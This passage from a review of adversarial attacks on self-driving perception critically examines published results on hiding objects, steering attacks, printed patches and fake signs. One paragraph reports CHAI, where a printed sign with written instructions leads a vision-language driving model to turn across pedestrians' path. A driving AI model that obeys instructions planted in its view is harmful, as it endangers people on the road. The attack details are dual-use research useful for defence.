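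As the perturbation grew, people were the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. For every class except people, a perturbation too small to notice hid the objects in most images. It is mildly reassuring that people were the hardest to hide, since missing a person is the most dangerous of these errors.

The order changed, however, when Teli and Oh compared the classes over the course of the optimisation, using the share of images in which the detector still found at least one object of the class. Stop signs moved from last place to second, and trucks came last.

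That measure also makes classes that appear in groups look harder to hide. If an attack hides each object independently 80 per cent of the time, the detector still finds at least one object in 20 per cent of images with one object, but in 67 per cent of images with five. People often appear in groups, while a stop sign is usually alone. Teli and Oh also counted the average number of objects found per image, but this number is higher for classes that appear in groups even before the attack.

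Training data may also explain part of the ranking. COCO has 64,115 training samples for people and 1,734 for stop signs, so the detector had far more chances to learn what people look like. The study also used these training images for the attack, so results on new street scenes could differ.

### One network with several perception tasks

A vehicle needs to do more than detect objects, and a single network often handles several perception tasks to save computation. Sobh, Hamed and colleagues attacked one such network, OmniDet, in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021). OmniDet's encoder computes features from a fisheye camera image, and four decoders use them to estimate distance, label every pixel, find moving objects and detect objects. The researchers attacked one task at a time on 100 images and measured the effect on all four.

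The table gives their white-box results for attacks without a chosen output. Distance error is relative to the network's own clean estimate, and the other columns give the percentage change in each task's accuracy score:

| Task under attack | Distance error | Pixel labels | Motion | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Pixel labels | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
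| Motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Object detection | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

An attack on the pixel labels harmed object detection almost as much as a direct attack did, but an attack on detection hardly changed the pixel labels. This helps a defender who compares the two outputs, as in the consistency check by Chen and colleagues, because an attack on the detector alone should make them disagree. The attacks had no common perturbation budget, so the results don't show which task is most vulnerable.

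Attacks on other tasks affected the motion task least, probably because Sobh and colleagues perturbed only one of the two successive frames that the motion decoder compares. An attacker who can alter the camera stream could perturb both.

Blurring the image removed much of the perturbation but was a poor defence for object detectors. An attack that raised or lowered the confidence of objects cut the detection score by 71.9 per cent. After blurring, the loss was 30.6 per cent, but blurring a clean image lowered the score by 34.3 per cent. A vehicle that blurred every frame would therefore lose about a third of its detection accuracy whether or not it was attacked.

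Distance estimates can also fail without any change to the detector. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, September 2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can make systems that estimate depth from images misjudge an obstacle's distance. The attack targets depth rather than labels, but it means that a camera-based distance estimate isn't always a reliable check on a detector.

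### Steering and acceleration

Sobh and colleagues left attacks on several tasks at once to future work. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked two outputs together, but the three models it attacked, CILRS, CILR and MotionTransformer, are end-to-end networks, which turn images directly into steering and acceleration without producing a list of objects.

UniAda computes one whole-image perturbation for all the frames of a video. In the tests, the attacker had full access to the model and wanted the vehicle to turn right and speed up. The budget was 2 for seven simulated videos and 5 for seven real ones. The loss for each control is

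L = (1/β) exp( −Δ/β ), with β = 2

where Δ is the change in the model's output in the direction the attacker wants. The loss is 0.5 when nothing has changed and shrinks as Δ grows. UniAda adds the losses for steering and acceleration, and adjusts their weights so that neither control falls behind.

UniAda sets the weight of each driving control by comparing how much of each initial loss remains. If 90 per cent remains for steering and 50 per cent for acceleration, the average is 70 per cent, and the ratios to that average are 1.29 and 0.71. UniAda raises these ratios to the tenth power, which gives about 12 and 0.03, and uses the results to set how strongly each control should influence the perturbation. Even a moderate imbalance therefore gives nearly all the influence to the control whose loss has fallen less.

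Zhang, Keung and colleagues compared the joint attack with attacks on one control for two of the three models. The table also includes their joint attack with fixed, equal weights. Each number is the average error in the intended direction:

| Attack | CILRS: steering | CILRS: speed | MotionTransformer: steering | MotionTransformer: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 23.7° | – | 3.26° | – |
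| Acceleration only | – | 19.5 km/h | – | 9.8 km/h |
| Both, equal weights | 22.2° | 21.9 km/h | 3.08° | 1.1 km/h |
| Both, adaptive weights | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 3.54° | 11.0 km/h |

The joint attack with adaptive weights beats both single attacks on both models. Zhang, Keung and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns for steering and acceleration complement each other.

But an attack on steering alone could have used the same perturbation, since the budget is the same. If it produced a smaller steering error, its search must have missed the best solution. The second goal may have helped the search escape a poor solution, which is useful in practice, but the result doesn't mean that two outputs are inherently easier to change than one.

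The equal-weight attack also shows that the goals can compete, as they do when an attacker relabels several objects. It was less effective on steering than the steering-only attack on both models, and on MotionTransformer it caused only about a ninth of the speed error that the acceleration-only attack did. Whether a joint attack does better or worse than a single-goal attack seems to depend heavily on how it balances its goals.

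MotionTransformer's steering error exceeded 3.5 degrees in 33.5 per cent of the frames, compared with 96.3 per cent for CILRS. Its errors may have been smaller partly because it also takes in optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves between frames, which the attack left unchanged.

Using video makes UniAda more realistic than attacks on single photographs, but the videos are recordings of 15 to 66 frames, so a wrong steering command doesn't change the later frames and nothing corrects the vehicle's course. UniAda also optimises each perturbation on the same video it uses to measure the error, so an attacker on the road would need to know the scene in advance. Perturbations computed on CILRS transferred only weakly to CILR, although the two models are closely related.

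### Distance, angle and printing

A whole-image perturbation requires access to the vehicle's camera stream. An attacker without that access has to change something in the scene, and can't control the distance or angle from which the camera will see it.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this defeats the attack. They perturbed 100 pictures of stop signs to make a YOLO detector miss them, printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The detector found the following shares of signs:

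| Printed sign | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 65% | 28% |
| Single-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At the shorter distance, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate, so printing alone did not destroy the perturbation. At 1.5 metres, none of the attacks had a clear effect. Lu and colleagues conclude that a vehicle would misread a sign only from a narrow range of distances and would read it correctly in most frames. However, the detector missed 72 per cent of the unperturbed signs at 1.5 metres, so the results at that distance are a poor test of an attack meant to hide signs.

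Lu and colleagues also did not design the attacks to withstand changes in distance or angle. They computed each perturbation for one digital image and left open whether a perturbation could work under most viewing conditions, so the title is much stronger than their conclusion.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, an attack that optimises a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. It allows for changes in the image's rotation, colour and scale by varying them during optimisation. A patch is easier to preserve in print than a faint perturbation because it can use strong, visible colours, but people can also see it.

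With patches added digitally to COCO images, SSD, the only detector not used to compute the patch, had an mAP of 32.1. With plain grey, white or random-noise patches, its mAP was between 52.1 and 56.9, so the pattern caused most of the drop. A patch computed on YOLOv5 alone reduced SSD's mAP to 37.5, which suggests that using a second detector to compute the patch made it somewhat more effective.

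The tests with printed patches are less informative. Zhu and colleagues show photographs in which detections are missing when the patch is present. The scenes include vehicles outdoors from several viewpoints, people and vehicles together, and people indoors. They describe the success rates as high but give no numbers. The photographs show that a printed patch can work from more than one viewpoint, but not how often it fails or for how much of a vehicle's approach it would hide an object.

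In the road test by Chen and colleagues, the detector missed the printed stop sign during only part of the vehicle's approach, which is closer to what Lu and colleagues predicted. A tracker that had already found the sign might well keep tracking it through the frames the detector missed.

Newer models offer no general protection against patches. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Liang, Luo and Yuan digitally added patches to people in 999 street images from the Waymo dataset. They computed a separate patch for each of eleven models, with full access to the model. They counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey patch, to exclude failures caused by covering part of the person. The attack succeeded in 86.1 per cent of these images on YOLO11s, 80.4 per cent on the transformer RT-DETRv2 and 38.7 per cent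 on YOLO26s. On five small vision-language models, which return boxes in response to text prompts, the rates ranged from 5.8 to 39.7 per cent.

Some models failed to detect the person, while others drew the box in the wrong place. Liang, Luo and Yuan consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous, because the rest of the system receives what looks like a normal detection. The danger may depend on how far the box moves. Their test counts any box with an IoU below 0.5 as a failure, but a planner might still brake for a box that covers part of the person.

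### Tests on production vehicles

The clearest evidence from commercial vehicles concerns false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the DiffSign attack on the traffic-sign recognition systems of two production brands. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers drove each vehicle past an adversarial sign ten times per scenario, with the sign either in front of the vehicle or off to the side. After each run, they moved the vehicle away and cleared its memory so that earlier detections would not carry over.

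The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of runs overall. Success meant that the vehicle's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. The test therefore shows that the recognition system accepted the false sign, but not that the vehicle braked. An attacker evidently didn't need any helper objects. A 5 km/h limit would be implausible on most roads, so these systems may do little to check a sign against its surroundings.

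Another attack, CHAI, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, places a sign with written instructions in view of a vision-language model instead of using perturbations. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports a success rate of 81.8 per cent on DriveLM, a driving model. In one example, a sign with an instruction to turn left caused the model to select a turn across the path of pedestrians, for whom it would normally have braked. Ismail describes tests in simulation and on a miniature car, and says the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet.

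### Context-aware attacks on the road

None of these video or physical tests gives several objects false labels that are consistent with each other. UniAda works on video but attacks models that output no labels. AdvAD hides objects, and DiffSign creates a single fake sign. The context-aware attacks by Cai and colleagues, by Bao and colleagues and in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* change individual dataset images. Among the physical attacks, SwitchPatch comes closest because its effect depends on a second real object, but it changes only how the sign is detected.

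An attacker with access to the camera stream could compute a new perturbation for every frame, but would have to finish each one before the next frame arrived and keep the attack plan consistent over time. If a car became a boat in one frame and a bird in the next, a tracker could detect the change even if each frame looked plausible on its own. GLOW's white-box success rate for two objects is 48 per cent, so an attack would succeed in three consecutive frames only 11 per cent of the time if frames were independent. Successive frames are similar, so the true rate would probably be higher.

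Without access to the stream, the attacker would need a separate patch for each object or one patch that affects them all. Each separate patch would have to keep working as the vehicle approached, while parked cars, pedestrians and signs moved across the image at different speeds. A single patch can affect objects far from it in the image, as Saha and colleagues' corner patch did, but on the road its apparent size and its position relative to the objects would change from frame to frame.
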